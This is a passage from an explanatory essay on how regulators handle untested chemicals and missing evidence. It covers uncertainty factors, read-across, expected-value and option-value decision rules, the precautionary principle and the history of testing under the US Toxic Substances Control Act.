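A regulator who has a distribution must still choose which number to use. The expected risk in the example is 1 in 100,000, but a cautious regulator might prefer 1 in 10,000, which the true risk has only a 5% chance of exceeding. Members of the 1994 committee could not agree on whether the EPA should favour models that are unlikely to understate a risk or those most likely to be true. Wilson thought that each side was right about a different kind of decision. Usually, analysts should start from best estimates and revise them when they have relevant evidence. An agency that makes many similar decisions may also need deliberately cautious rules, which its staff should set aside only with strong evidence.

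### Uncertainty factors

For most harms other than cancer, regulators have long dealt with thin data by using uncertainty factors. Toxicologists find the highest dose that caused no observed harm in an animal study and divide it by a factor for each important source of uncertainty. The usual factors are 10 for differences between animals and people and another 10 for differences among people. If that dose is 50 mg/kg/day in rats, dividing by 100 gives a reference dose of 0.5 mg/kg/day, a daily dose unlikely to cause appreciable harm over a lifetime. The EPA applies further factors if, for example, the study was short or even its lowest dose caused harm.

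Better data can replace these factors. For boron, the EPA had measurements of how quickly the kidneys of pregnant rats and pregnant women remove the chemical, and it used them to reduce the combined factor from 100 to 66.

Uncertainty factors are less cautious than many people assume. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* concludes that they don't represent the worst case and that the scientists who proposed them never intended them to. Data on people are too sparse to show whether the usual factor of 100 overstates or understates the risk.

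The method also requires at least one study to start from, and the EPA caps the product of the uncertainty factors at 3,000. If gaps in the data would call for a larger number, the agency doesn't set a reference dose. There is a case for this, since a limit that consists mostly of uncertainty factors is based on little evidence about the chemical. But it means the EPA sets a strict reference dose for a chemical with poor data and none for a chemical with even worse data.

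Congress took a different approach to pesticides, making the limit stricter when data are missing. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 requires the EPA to apply an extra tenfold factor to protect infants and children, unless the agency has enough evidence to choose a different one. The National Research Council reported that the EPA had found the tenfold factor unnecessary in 48 of 59 cases. Pesticide makers must submit many more studies than makers of most industrial chemicals, so evidence can be expected to displace this default fairly often, though the figure could also mean that the agency set the factor aside too easily.

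### Read-across

When a chemical has no suitable study of its own, assessors can sometimes predict its toxicity from test results on similar chemicals, a method called read-across. For example, when a pesticide breaks down in a plant, it can leave behind substances that nobody has tested. *Guidance on the establishment of the residue definition for dietary risk assessment* explains how assessors can use tests of whether the pesticide causes genetic damage to predict whether its breakdown products do too.

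The main danger in judging an untested chemical by a similar one is that small differences in structure can matter a great deal. The solvents hexane and heptane differ by one carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms. Hexane can cause serious nerve damage because the body converts it into a substance that attacks nerves. Heptane is much less harmful to nerves because the body converts very little of it into the corresponding substance. Someone who used data on heptane to predict the effects of hexane would have missed the hazard.

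European regulators therefore expect a detailed justification. *Mechanistic read-across comes of age* describes the framework that ECHA's experts use to check, among other things, whether the chemicals have similar enough structures and whether the body handles them in the same way. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which calls read-across one of the most common alternatives to animal testing, published its own *Guidance on the use of read‐across for chemical safety assessment* in 2025.

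According to *Read Across for Toxicological Data Gap Filling*, evaluators have not accepted a significant proportion of companies' read-across submissions. An earlier review, *Toward Good Read-Across Practice (GRAP) Guidance*, looked at 388 proposals for new tests under REACH. Of these, 81 involved read-across, and ECHA approved 50 of them at least in part. Companies typically proposed to test some members of a group of chemicals and apply the results to the rest. In many decisions, ECHA reminded the company that it was approving only the testing plan and that the company would have to check later whether the read-across still made sense.

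Acceptance rates measure how persuasive the arguments were, not how accurate the predictions were. *Modeling Chronic Toxicity* tests accuracy by comparing computer predictions from chemical structure with long-term animal studies. Repeated animal studies of the same chemical often give different results, so predictions can't be expected to match them perfectly. For chemicals similar enough to those in the training data, the predictions varied about as much as the experiments did. For less similar chemicals, the predictions had larger errors but still beat random guessing. The method is therefore least reliable for a new kind of chemical with no similar tested chemicals, where assessors also have the least other evidence.

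### The threshold of toxicological concern

Regulators may use a threshold of toxicological concern for a chemical with no close analogue. This is a daily intake low enough that even an untested chemical is unlikely to cause appreciable harm. Of the tools in regular use, it is probably the closest to the committee's default distributions, because it is also based on the spread of toxicity among tested chemicals.

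To derive the main thresholds, toxicologists sorted several hundred tested chemicals into three classes by structure. For each class, they found the dose at which 95% of the chemicals caused no observed harm and divided it by 100. EFSA's threshold is 30 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per day for the class with the least worrying structures and 1.5 for the class with the most worrying ones. If a chemical's structure suggests it could damage DNA, the threshold is 0.0025. EFSA doesn't apply the method to some substances, including metals and certain groups of very potent carcinogens.

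Mohar, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Framework for In Silico Toxicity Screening of Novel Odorants*, used such thresholds to estimate the highest safe concentration of an untested odorant in solution. They adapted two published decision trees, one for predicting whether a chemical causes mutations and one for predicting its general toxicity, and ran them in free software. They assigned each odorant a threshold based on the predictions.

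The dose in the invented example, 0.001 mg/kg/day, equals one microgram per kilogram per day. If the chemical's structure gave no sign that it could damage DNA, this dose would fall below the strictest of the three main thresholds, and an assessor would probably not ask for more data. If there were such a sign, the dose would be 400 times the threshold for such chemicals. An assessor can therefore use the thresholds to treat an untested chemical as harmless, but only at a stated dose and for stated reasons.

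### Replacing bisphenol A with bisphenol S

Assuming zero risk also gives companies a reason to replace a well-studied chemical with a less-studied one. Suppose a manufacturer uses a solvent with a known potency of 0.005 and is considering an untested substitute from the same invented reference class. At a dose of 0.001 mg/kg/day, the old solvent has a lifetime risk of 5 in a million, while the substitute has an expected risk of about 10 in a million. Switching would double the expected risk, but under the unstated default of zero risk, it would appear to eliminate it.

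Something similar happened with bisphenol A (BPA), which manufacturers have used in hard plastics, food can linings and till receipts. It is one of the most heavily studied industrial chemicals, and many researchers have linked it to hormonal effects. As regulators restricted BPA and customers began to avoid it, some manufacturers switched to bisphenol S (BPS), particularly in receipts. BPS has a very similar structure, but toxicologists had studied it much less. Anyone who counted only established hazards would have concluded that the switch made receipts safer.

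Johanna Rochester and Ashley Bolden reviewed the research on BPS in 2015 and found that its hormonal potency was of the same order of magnitude as BPA's. ECHA added BPS to its list of substances of very high concern in January 2023 because it is toxic to reproduction and disrupts hormones.

Read-across would have given an earlier warning, since the obvious analogue for BPS is BPA. The committee's default distributions might not have helped much, because it thought the data on some harms, including reproductive toxicity, were too thin. *Alternatives Assessment Frameworks*, a review of 20 frameworks for choosing substitutes, calls for research to identify a core set of hazards that such comparisons should cover. It also says that no framework can provide certainty about the trade-offs.

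### What the EPA has done since 2009

The EPA has developed a faster way to test chemicals and does not appear to have adopted default potency distributions for untested ones. Traditional toxicity testing and assessment often take eight or more years, according to the EPA. In its new method, the EPA Transcriptomic Assessment Product (ETAP), scientists give animals a chemical for a short time and look for the dose at which the animals' gene activity changes. Earlier studies found that doses that disrupt gene activity also cause harm in long-term tests. The scientists use the result to set a daily dose that is likely to be safe over a lifetime.

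The EPA intends ETAP for chemicals with no accessible repeated-dose animal studies or suitable human evidence. According to an EPA presentation, the goal is to go from buying the chemical to publishing the assessment in less than nine months. The agency published the first assessment in March 2024. ETAP produces data on the chemical itself, which is better than an estimate from a reference class, but it doesn't help until someone tests the chemical.

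AIHA's *Technical Guidance Summarizes Default Values in EPA Risk Assessments* (2025) describes a list of default assumptions that the EPA released in November 2025 for its reviews of new chemicals. They include how much of a chemical stays in factory equipment before workers clean it. These defaults help assessors estimate exposure, but not toxicity.

Critics say that the EPA still gives too little weight to gaps in the data on chemicals already on the market. *Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) Implementation* examines the first ten risk evaluations the EPA carried out after Congress amended the law in 2016. The agency used its power to order tests for only one of the ten chemicals, a pigment called PV29, and it asked for data on solubility and workplace exposure but not for health studies. It still concluded that some uses of the ten chemicals did not pose an unreasonable risk. UCSF PRHE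 (2025), a reproductive health programme at the University of California, San Francisco, urged the EPA to assume that every suspected health effect has some probability of occurring unless strong evidence shows otherwise.

Since April 2026 the EPA has also been questioning existing toxicity values. Many of these come from the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), which the agency created in 1985 to make toxicity assessments consistent across its offices. In the memo *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments* (2026), EPA deputy administrator David Fotouhi noted that Congress had never authorised the programme. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), he told EPA offices to consider whether the IRIS information they have relied on represents the best available science, and advised states and tribes to decide whether to keep IRIS-based standards or develop their own toxicity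 criteria. ProPublica, which obtained the memo, reports that he also cautioned outside bodies against using IRIS assessments in future regulations.

Reviewing old values could improve them, since some may be out of date. But if an office drops a value without replacing it, its assessors could treat a tested chemical as if it posed no risk, as they do with untested ones.

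## Choosing a default when there is no evidence

A regulator who has estimated the probability that an untested product is hazardous still has to decide what to do with it. The simplest method is to compare expected gains and losses. Suppose that going ahead brings a benefit B whatever happens, and also causes a loss L if the hazard is real, which has probability p. Going ahead is then worth B − pL on average, and holding the product back is worth zero. So going ahead is better only if:

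p < B / L

Let B be 10 units and L be 200, where the units could be lives, money or anything else that can be added up. The cut-off is 10/200, or 5%. The untested chemical in the invented example had a 10% probability of causing cancer, so going ahead is worth 10 − 20, or −10 units, and the regulator should hold it back. A negative result from the test with 80% power lowers the probability to 2.3%, so going ahead is worth about 5.4 units and the regulator should allow it.

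The higher the stakes, the lower the cut-off. If L were 20, the cut-off would be 50%, and the chemical could go on sale untested. If L were 2,000, the cut-off would be 0.5%, and even the good negative result would not be enough to allow the sale.

### Waiting for a test

The regulator can also wait and test. There is an 87.5% chance of a negative result, after which going ahead is worth about 5.43 units. After a positive result, the regulator holds the chemical back and gets zero. Testing first is therefore worth 0.875 × 5.43, or 4.75 units. Without a test, the best choice is to hold the chemical back, which is worth zero, so the regulator should be willing to give up as much as 4.75 units for the test.

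A test is useful only if its result could change the decision. At 20% power, a negative result would leave the probability at 8.6%, still above the cut-off, so the regulator would hold the chemical back whatever the result. In this example, the power has to exceed 55% for a negative result to bring the probability below the cut-off.

Waiting usually means losing some benefit. Suppose the 10 units of benefit arrive evenly over ten years and the test takes two years, like the standard rodent study. A regulator who tests first gives up 2 units of benefit on any chemical that passes. The table shows the expected value of each choice for different prior probabilities, assuming the test is free and the possible loss stays at 200. The expected value of holding back is always zero.

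| Prior probability of the hazard | Go ahead now | Test first, no delay | Test first, two-year delay | Best choice given the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.8 | 9.8 | 7.8 | Go ahead |
| 1% | 8.0 | 9.0 | 7.1 | Go ahead |
| 3% | 4.0 | 8.1 | 6.2 | Test first |
| 10% | −10 | 4.75 | 3.0 | Test first |
| 30% | −50 | 0 | 0 | Hold back |

When the delay is included, testing first is the best choice for priors between about 1.6% and 16.5%. Below that range, the benefits lost to the delay outweigh the harm that the test would probably prevent. Above it, the remaining risk is too high even after a negative result.

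Delay loses too much of the benefit when most of it comes early, as it might with a treatment during an epidemic. If waiting used up 6 of the 10 units, the remaining 4 would not justify a 2.3% chance of losing 200, so the test would be pointless.

In practice, agencies can rarely do this calculation. Until 2023, US government guidance allowed agencies to defer a decision while they gathered data, but the government also warned them that delay has costs. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) discusses this guidance. An agency would in principle calculate the costs of delay, but Sunstein thinks this is unlikely to be possible because the agency lacks the information it is waiting for.

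### Harm that cannot be undone

A company could also sell the product while the test is running and withdraw it if the test finds a hazard. Whether this is wise depends largely on whether the harm is reversible.

If the harm from the hazard with a 3% prior builds up by 20 units for each year of sales and stops when sales stop, selling during the test is worth about 7.3 units and waiting about 6.5, so the product should go on sale. If instead the whole loss of 200 units becomes unavoidable on the first day, as it might with an organism that spreads by itself, a positive result would come too late to help. Selling at once is then worth 4 units and waiting 6.2, so the regulator should wait.

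This extra reason to wait is known as option value, or quasi-option value. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, derived it for the irreversible development of wilderness. They showed that preserving the land for now has extra value if people may later learn how much it is worth, even for a decision-maker who is not risk-averse.

In the example, someone who ignored the chance to learn would sell now, because selling now is worth 4 and selling in two years is worth 2. The test raises the value of waiting from 2 to 6.2, so the option value is 4.2.

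The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, lists three conditions for option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. A ban on an untested product therefore has no option value if nobody then tests the product, though the ban may still be right for other reasons. The OECD also points out that the costs of a policy can be irreversible, for example when companies have to buy equipment with only one use. In that case, option value can be a reason to delay the policy.

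Similarly, an AI developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one whose weights (the numbers that make up the model) people have already downloaded.

### When nobody can defend a probability

A new technology may have no tested reference class, and therefore no probability that anyone can defend. This is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from ordinary risk in 1921.

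Regulators can apply the B/L rule without knowing the exact probability of harm. If experts agree only that the probability is between 6% and 30%, it is above the 5% cut-off and the regulator should hold the product back. If they agree that it is between 1% and 4%, the product can go ahead. Sunstein recommends a similar approach, called breakeven analysis. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worthwhile because even the lowest estimate of its benefits exceeds its cost.

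The choice is difficult when the range includes the cut-off. Some philosophers and economists then turn to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In the example, the worst outcome is −190 for going ahead and zero for holding back, so a regulator who follows maximin will hold the chemical back. The regulator will do this whenever L is greater than B, even if the hazard is extremely unlikely.

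Maximin can mean giving up a large possible gain to avoid a small possible loss. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares an option that yields either 7 or 6 with one that yields either 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first because its worst outcome is better by 1, even though the second's best outcome is better by 8.

Minimax regret also works without probabilities but can give the opposite answer to maximin. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best available choice would have, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Sven Ove Hansson in which a lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary or might not work, and would do some harm to animals that drink the water. If the death of the lake counts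 as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the worst outcome of adding it is −17, when the lake dies anyway. The worst outcome of doing nothing is −12, so maximin favours doing nothing. But the largest regret is 5 from adding it and 7 from doing nothing, so minimax regret favours adding it. Each rule has supporters who regard it as the correct way to be cautious.

Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls maximin a terrible idea for regulation in general, but attractive under certain conditions. He rejects Milton Friedman's objection that Knightian uncertainty doesn't exist because people's choices reveal the probabilities they assign. Sunstein answers that one could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, but that doesn't mean the dogs have any basis for them.

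Sunstein's more serious worry is about societies that face many hazards. A society might face 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with hazards that are very bad but not catastrophic, some of which have a 90% chance of happening. Under maximin, it might spend everything on the first catastrophe and have nothing left for the hazards that are very likely to occur.

He would use maximin only after asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and what one gives up by avoiding it. That seems right, and it restores a rough comparison of B and L even without p. Ignoring the unquantified catastrophe would also be a mistake. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, warns that leaving such outcomes out of a cost-benefit analysis could seriously skew it, and his examples include runaway AI.

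### Versions of the precautionary principle

Governments have mostly expressed their approach to missing evidence through the precautionary principle, which has several quite different versions.

In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. But this principle doesn't oblige anyone to act, and it doesn't assign the burden of proof.

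The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), which scientists, lawyers, officials and activists wrote at a meeting in Wisconsin, is stronger. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if the causal links are not fully established. The threat need not be serious or irreversible, and the activity's proponent bears the burden of proof. It doesn't separate the burden of production from the burden of persuasion or specify how much proof is enough.

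Under the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), officials should identify a potentially harmful effect and have scientists evaluate it as fully as possible before invoking the principle. If scientists still cannot determine the risk, politicians decide whether to act, and they may choose not to. Any measures should be proportionate, consistent with similar measures, based on the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting, and open to revision.

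The Commission was willing to shift the burden of proof to producers case by case, but not as a general rule. EU law already required companies to do the scientific work before selling drugs, pesticides and food additives. For most other products, consumers and their associations had to demonstrate the danger, according to the official summary, EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*.

All three texts start from a threat or some other sign of harm, so they don't fit many unassessed hazards well. If a substance has no cancer data and nothing about it looks suspicious, it is unclear whether it raises a "threat". The Commission's version requires reasonable grounds for concern, and a lack of data may not provide any. An older text, the UN's World Charter for Nature of 1982, covers this case by stating that activities should not go ahead when their potential adverse effects are not fully understood.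 Taken literally, that would rule out almost everything, because very few activities have effects that are fully understood.

### Sunstein's objection and two replies

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts weak versions of the principle, such as the one in the Rio Declaration. He thinks they are truisms, but useful ones, because some people demand certainty before acting. In one survey, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that no one should take costly steps against global warming until we are sure it is a problem.

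He criticizes the strong version, under which governments must regulate any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He objects that it "leads in no direction at all". A ban on nuclear power may increase the use of coal. A strict limit on arsenic in drinking water could force small water companies to close, and their customers might then dig wells with even more arsenic. In each case the regulation creates a possible risk to health, so the strong version forbids both the regulation and the activity.

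Sunstein argues that people overlook this because they notice losses more than missed gains, assume nature is benign, and focus on whichever risk comes to mind most easily.

The B/L rule can accommodate his point. The example assumed that holding the chemical back is worth zero, but this is often false. Suppose people would otherwise keep using an older chemical with an expected loss of 12 units. Going ahead, worth −10, is then better than holding back, worth −12, and the cut-off rises from 5% to (10 + 12)/200, or 11%.

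One reply to Sunstein is that he attacks a principle few people hold. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the risks of acting and of not acting are rarely equal, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. But he is right that a regulator needs a way to compare the two risks, and his critics have tried to provide one.

In a 2006 essay, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed limiting the principle to cases where maximin makes sense. He took three conditions for this from John Rawls's work on justice: nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the decision-maker cares little about the gains lost by being cautious, and the rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic. He thought climate change met these conditions, because its effects could be catastrophic while the cost of stabilising emissions was manageable.

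This version escapes the paralysis, but perhaps only by avoiding the hard cases. If a precaution requires us to give up little that we care about and prevents a possible catastrophe, almost any sensible rule will favour it. Sunstein makes this criticism, and so does Daniel Steel in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, although Steel defends the precautionary principle. Gardiner also thought that genetically modified crops were a good candidate for his rule, an example Sunstein now considers badly out of date. *There is no core to precaution* goes further, disputing that any single rule can capture what people mean by precaution, and looks instead to a variety of practices used in navigation.

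Steel keeps the principle general but makes its parts adjustable. Every application needs a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a precaution. An example is "if there is some scientific evidence that an activity will cause irreversible harm, replace it where feasible". He adds three constraints:

- Uncertainty must not become a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats.
- The same version of the principle that supports a precaution must not also count against it. He calls this consistency.
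- Among the precautions that pass this test, one should prefer the cheaper. He calls this efficiency.

Suppose a regulator wants to ban an untested hospital disinfectant under the version "if nobody has ruled out that an action will cause serious harm, don't take it". Nobody has ruled out that the ban will cause serious harm by letting infections spread, so this version also forbids the ban and fails the consistency requirement. The regulator could demand more evidence before imposing a ban, or choose a milder precaution, such as ordering a test while hospitals keep using the disinfectant. On this view, a complete lack of evidence will often justify a test but not a ban.

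Steel argues that global warming could be catastrophic, while an effective carbon tax would not be. He expects the tax to cost between 1% and 3.5% of world output by 2050. The philosopher Neil Manson, reviewing the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, asks how one is supposed to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. He also worries about counting the same harm two or three times if cautious scientists write a report and cautious regulators then apply a cautious rule to it.

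Steel seems to have answered the charge of incoherence. But anyone who applies his version still has to judge how bad each outcome would be, which is much like estimating B and L.

### The case for evidentiary defaults

Sunstein's objection doesn't by itself support letting untested products go ahead, since that also carries risks. Defenders of evidentiary defaults have further arguments.

One objection to a precautionary default is that people lose the benefits of products it delays or blocks. Sunstein describes the "drug lag", in which long testing requirements protect patients from bad drugs but also keep good ones from them. Another of his examples is golden rice, a genetically modified crop that could improve nutrition in poor countries. The people who would have been healthier with a product that never arrived are hard to identify, so regulators may give them too little weight. The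 Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market group, argues in *Reject the Precautionary Principle, a Threat to Technological Progress* that people often adopt new technologies because they are safer than the old ones.

Caution also costs money, and some economists think the expense causes deaths by making people poorer and therefore less healthy. Sunstein cites estimates of one death for every $7.25 million or $15 million of regulatory spending. At the lower figure, a rule that costs $200 million could cause about 28 deaths. He doesn't endorse either number, and researchers dispute whether the effect exists.

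A second argument is that a company required to prove its product completely safe could never finish, because any test can miss a hazard. By the rule of three, even 3,000 trials without harm leave open a risk of up to 0.1%.

This is a good argument against demanding certainty but a weak one against a precautionary default with a realistic standard of proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a common misconception that shifting the burden of proof means requiring absolute certainty. In the example, the manufacturer only has to bring the probability below 5%, which one good test is enough to do.

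The hardest argument to answer is that there are too many conceivable hazards. If a regulator requires 20 independent tests for different hazards, each with a 5% false-positive rate, a harmless product has a 64% chance of failing at least one. With 100 tests, the chance is over 99%. If a hazard had a prior probability of 0.1%, a positive result from the example's test would raise it to only 1.6%, still below the cut-off.

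But a large number of hazards can also make approval a mistake. Suppose a product has 100 possible hazards, each with a probability of 0.1% and a loss of 200. Each is far below the cut-off, but together they have an expected loss of 20, twice the benefit. A regulator who considered them one at a time would wrongly approve the product.

In practice, both sides narrow the list. Hopster observes that scholars of the precautionary principle all seem to agree that precaution requires a realistic possibility of harm. This requirement excludes many imaginary hazards, but it doesn't help with a realistic hazard that nobody has thought of, such as the one from the humidifier disinfectants.

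The main weakness of an evidentiary default is its effect on companies' incentives. Suppose a manufacturer would earn 4 units of profit from the example chemical and would not have to pay for any harm. If it is allowed to sell the chemical untested, testing can only hurt it, because a 12.5% chance of a positive result that ends sales lowers its expected profit from 4 to 3.5, before the cost of the test. If it cannot sell without a negative result, the same test raises its expected profit from zero to 3.5. A default can therefore determine whether anyone produces the evidence that would displace it. Liability for harm would weaken this effect, but only if victims could later trace the harm to the product.

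Waiting for evidence of harm before acting makes most sense as a default when the possible loss is modest, the benefits come early, and the available tests are weak. It is hard to defend when a cheap and powerful test exists and the harm would be large or permanent. People disagree about whether AI policy should wait for such evidence, and the answer depends largely on which of these descriptions fits.

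### What makes a default workable

Under either default, people need to know what evidence would change the decision. Sunstein remarks that when the burden of proof moves to a product's proponent, everything depends on what the proponent must show. A usable standard has to be more specific than "show that it is safe". It could require the proponent to show, with a test of at least 80% power, that the probability of a particular hazard is below 5%, although regulators would more often name particular studies than probabilities. An evidentiary default needs a standard too, or a company can dismiss each worrying study as inconclusive.

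The response should also be proportionate to the stakes. Sunstein suggests that weak evidence of harm might justify only research, stronger evidence a duty to inform the public, and even stronger evidence regulatory controls. The European Commission likewise lists measures short of a ban, such as reducing exposure, setting provisional limits and advising vulnerable groups. These can be better than banning a product or allowing it without conditions. If limits on the example chemical's use cut the benefit from 10 to 8 and the possible loss from 200 to 50, the cut-off would rise to 16%. The untested chemical could then go ahead with those limits, and would be worth 8 − 5, or 3 units, the same as waiting two years for the test.

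The larger the possible loss, the more power a test needs before a negative result is enough to clear the chemical. With a loss of 2,000 and a cut-off of 0.5%, the test would need a power of about 96%, instead of 55%.

Finally, there has to be a way to replace the default. World Trade Organization rules on food safety and on animal and plant health provide a model. A country may restrict a product when the scientific evidence is insufficient, but it must base the restriction on the available information, seek the missing evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time. The European Commission interprets these rules to mean that the restriction can last as long as the science remains inadequate, but that a government should not use tight budgets or other political priorities to excuse long delays in the research.

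A default used when there is no evidence needs the same kind of way out. Someone must have the power to order the first study without already having the evidence it is supposed to produce.

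## How US chemical law left substances untested

For forty years, the EPA could seldom order the first study of an industrial chemical unless it already had some reason to think the chemical was dangerous. Its powers came from the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), which covers most chemicals other than pesticides, drugs, cosmetics and food additives. Congress declared in the Act's opening section that companies should be responsible for developing adequate data on the chemicals they make, but the detailed provisions mostly left it to the EPA to get the data.

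### How the 1976 Act worked

When the EPA began its reviews in 1979, about 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce, and the Act let all of them stay there untested. The EPA could review these chemicals but generally had no duty or deadline to do so, according to *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

A company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the EPA at least 90 days in advance. It had to describe the chemical's expected uses and production volume and hand over any test results it already had. It didn't have to run any tests, and only about 15% of notices included health or safety data. If the EPA did nothing within the 90 days, the company could start production. Unless the EPA had issued a special rule for that chemical, the company could later make far more of it or sell it for other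 uses without telling the agency.

EPA staff therefore had to predict the toxicity of most new chemicals from computer models and from tests of similar chemicals. The agency believed these methods produced false alarms more often than they missed hazards, but it had not validated their overall accuracy. In a 2001 study by the manufacturer PPG Industries, predictions of certain polymers' toxicity were highly accurate for rainbow trout but wrong about a quarter of the time for algae.

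To order tests, the EPA had to take three steps:

1. It had to find either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in substantial quantities and that people or the environment might have substantial exposure to it.
2. It had to find that existing data were too thin to predict the chemical's effects and that testing was necessary.
3. It had to issue a regulation, which could take years, and be ready to defend it in court.

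The EPA could require companies to test a chemical on the basis of either suspected risk or exposure. A federal appeals court ruled in 1988 that the agency needed only a "more-than-theoretical" basis for suspecting a risk, and the exposure route required no evidence of toxicity. The common criticism that the EPA needed evidence of risk before it could get evidence of risk is therefore slightly exaggerated. But the agency could not use either route for a chemical that was made in modest amounts, had no test results and didn't resemble anything known to be harmful. The EPA also knew little about how companies used existing chemicals or who came into contact with them, so even substantial exposure could be hard to show.

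In 1979 the EPA began negotiating voluntary testing agreements with companies. A federal court ruled in 1984 that the agency could not use these in place of the regulations the Act required. The EPA then switched to enforceable agreements, which covered about 60 chemicals by 2005. Of the original 62,000 chemicals, the agency had by then required tests for fewer than 200 and internally reviewed only about 2%.

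Even good evidence of harm did not guarantee action. To restrict an existing chemical, the EPA had to show that it posed an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome adequate restriction. In 1989, after ten years of work, it banned most uses of asbestos, a known human carcinogen. A federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail. As of 2005, the EPA had regulated only five existing chemicals or chemical groups under this part of the Act.

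New chemicals got more scrutiny. The EPA's reviews led to some action on more than 3,500 of the 32,000 that companies submitted. For over 1,200 of these, the agency issued orders, some of which required worker protections until someone produced more data. Companies withdrew their notices for another 1,600, sometimes because the EPA had asked for tests and they doubted that sales would cover the cost. A new chemical could therefore face demands for data while competing with an older one that nobody had reviewed.

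### Counting the untested chemicals

The National Research Council, part of the National Academies, published the first large count in 1984. It drew a random sample of 675 substances from lists of about 53,500, which included drugs, pesticides and industrial chemicals, and checked whether each had a minimum of toxicity information. Among industrial chemicals with production above a million pounds a year, 78% lacked this minimum.

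Expert committees then examined 100 of the substances that had this minimum. They estimated that about 18% of all drug ingredients had enough test data to assess their health hazards fully, compared with 10% of pesticide ingredients, 5% of food additives, 2% of cosmetic ingredients and essentially no industrial chemicals. These estimates are rough, because the committees examined only 10 to 20 substances in each category. But drugs and pesticides, the two categories with the longest history of compulsory testing, had the highest percentages, which suggests that the law made a difference. Most drug ingredients still fell short, partly because the committees could not see companies' confidential data.

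The best short-term toxicity test for a given substance was usually good enough that nobody needed to repeat it, but this was true of only a third to a half of the long-term studies.

In 1997, Roe and colleagues at the Environmental Defense Fund found that 71% of a random sample of 100 high-volume chemicals lacked the minimum set of health screening tests. Over 90% had some test of short-term toxicity, usually of whether a dose would kill, but more than half had no long-term test. Roe and colleagues concluded that testing had not improved significantly since 1984. The 1984 and 1997 figures can't reliably show a trend, because the studies used different standards and different kinds of samples. The 71% figure also has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

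The EPA responded in 1998 by examining all 2,863 high-volume chemicals instead of a sample. It looked for publicly available data on six basic endpoints, covering toxicity and what happens to a chemical in the environment. It found no data on any endpoint for 43% of the chemicals, data on some for 50%, and data on all six for 7%.

The chemical industry did its own count, and people disagree about what it showed. Roe (2002), in *Toxic Chemical Control Policy*, reports that 94% of the chemicals lacked a complete public set of health screening results. Applegate and Baer (2006), in *Strategies for Closing the Chemical Data Gap*, write that the industry association found full data for 47%, while others concluded from the same study that 91% lacked a full public set. Part of the disagreement is probably about whether to count unpublished tests, since a chemical may have been tested even if the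 public can't see the results and be reassured by them.

### The High Production Volume Challenge

In 1998, these counts led the EPA to launch the High Production Volume Challenge, a voluntary testing programme developed with the Environmental Defense Fund and the chemical industry. The EPA asked companies to "sponsor" about 2,800 chemicals and supply a basic set of data on each, or face regulation. Companies could supply the data from existing studies, predictions or new tests.

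*Animal Use and Lessons Learned in the U.S. High Production Volume Chemicals* (Bishop, Manuppello and colleagues, 2012) reviewed the results up to January 2010. By then, companies had submitted plans for 1,420 of the chemicals. Companies dealt with many of the others through a parallel international programme. The plans had to address six endpoints that normally call for animal tests. Companies met 55% of these data requirements with read-across from similar chemicals, 27% with existing test results and only 6.6% with new animal tests.

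For most of the remaining substances, companies argued that testing made no sense. Butyllithium, for example, reacts so violently with air, moisture and living tissue that researchers would probably have had to kill the test animals long before the study ended. The EPA agreed that butyllithium was unsuitable for testing.

Bishop and her colleagues, who worked for the animal-rights group PETA, regard the small number of new tests as a success. They estimate that the programme used about 127,000 animals, compared with 3.5 million for a full set of separate tests. They also say that the Environmental Defense Fund and the EPA overlooked many databases in their counts. The 27% gives this claim some support, since it shows that many chemicals had more data than the public record suggested. The 55% is harder to judge, because the reliability of read-across depends on how similar the chemicals are.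 The programme filled many gaps in the record, mostly without testing the chemicals in question.

Because the programme was voluntary, the EPA also had little power over what companies did. After reviewing their plans, it recommended 154 additional tests, and the companies declined 79 of them. As of 2005, more than 300 high-volume chemicals had no sponsor, according to the GAO. If the new data on a chemical looked worrying, the EPA still had to prove an unreasonable risk before it could restrict the chemical.

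### Why a company might prefer not to know

Companies have little reason to test a substance when the law lets them sell it until there is evidence of harm, and the cost of testing weakens that reason further. Suppose a product earns its manufacturer 10 units, and a safety test costs 1 unit and has a 12.5% chance of finding a hazard that ends sales. A manufacturer that tests earns 0.875 × 10 − 1, or 7.75 units, on average. One that doesn't test earns 10 units if the law allows untested sales and nothing if it doesn't.

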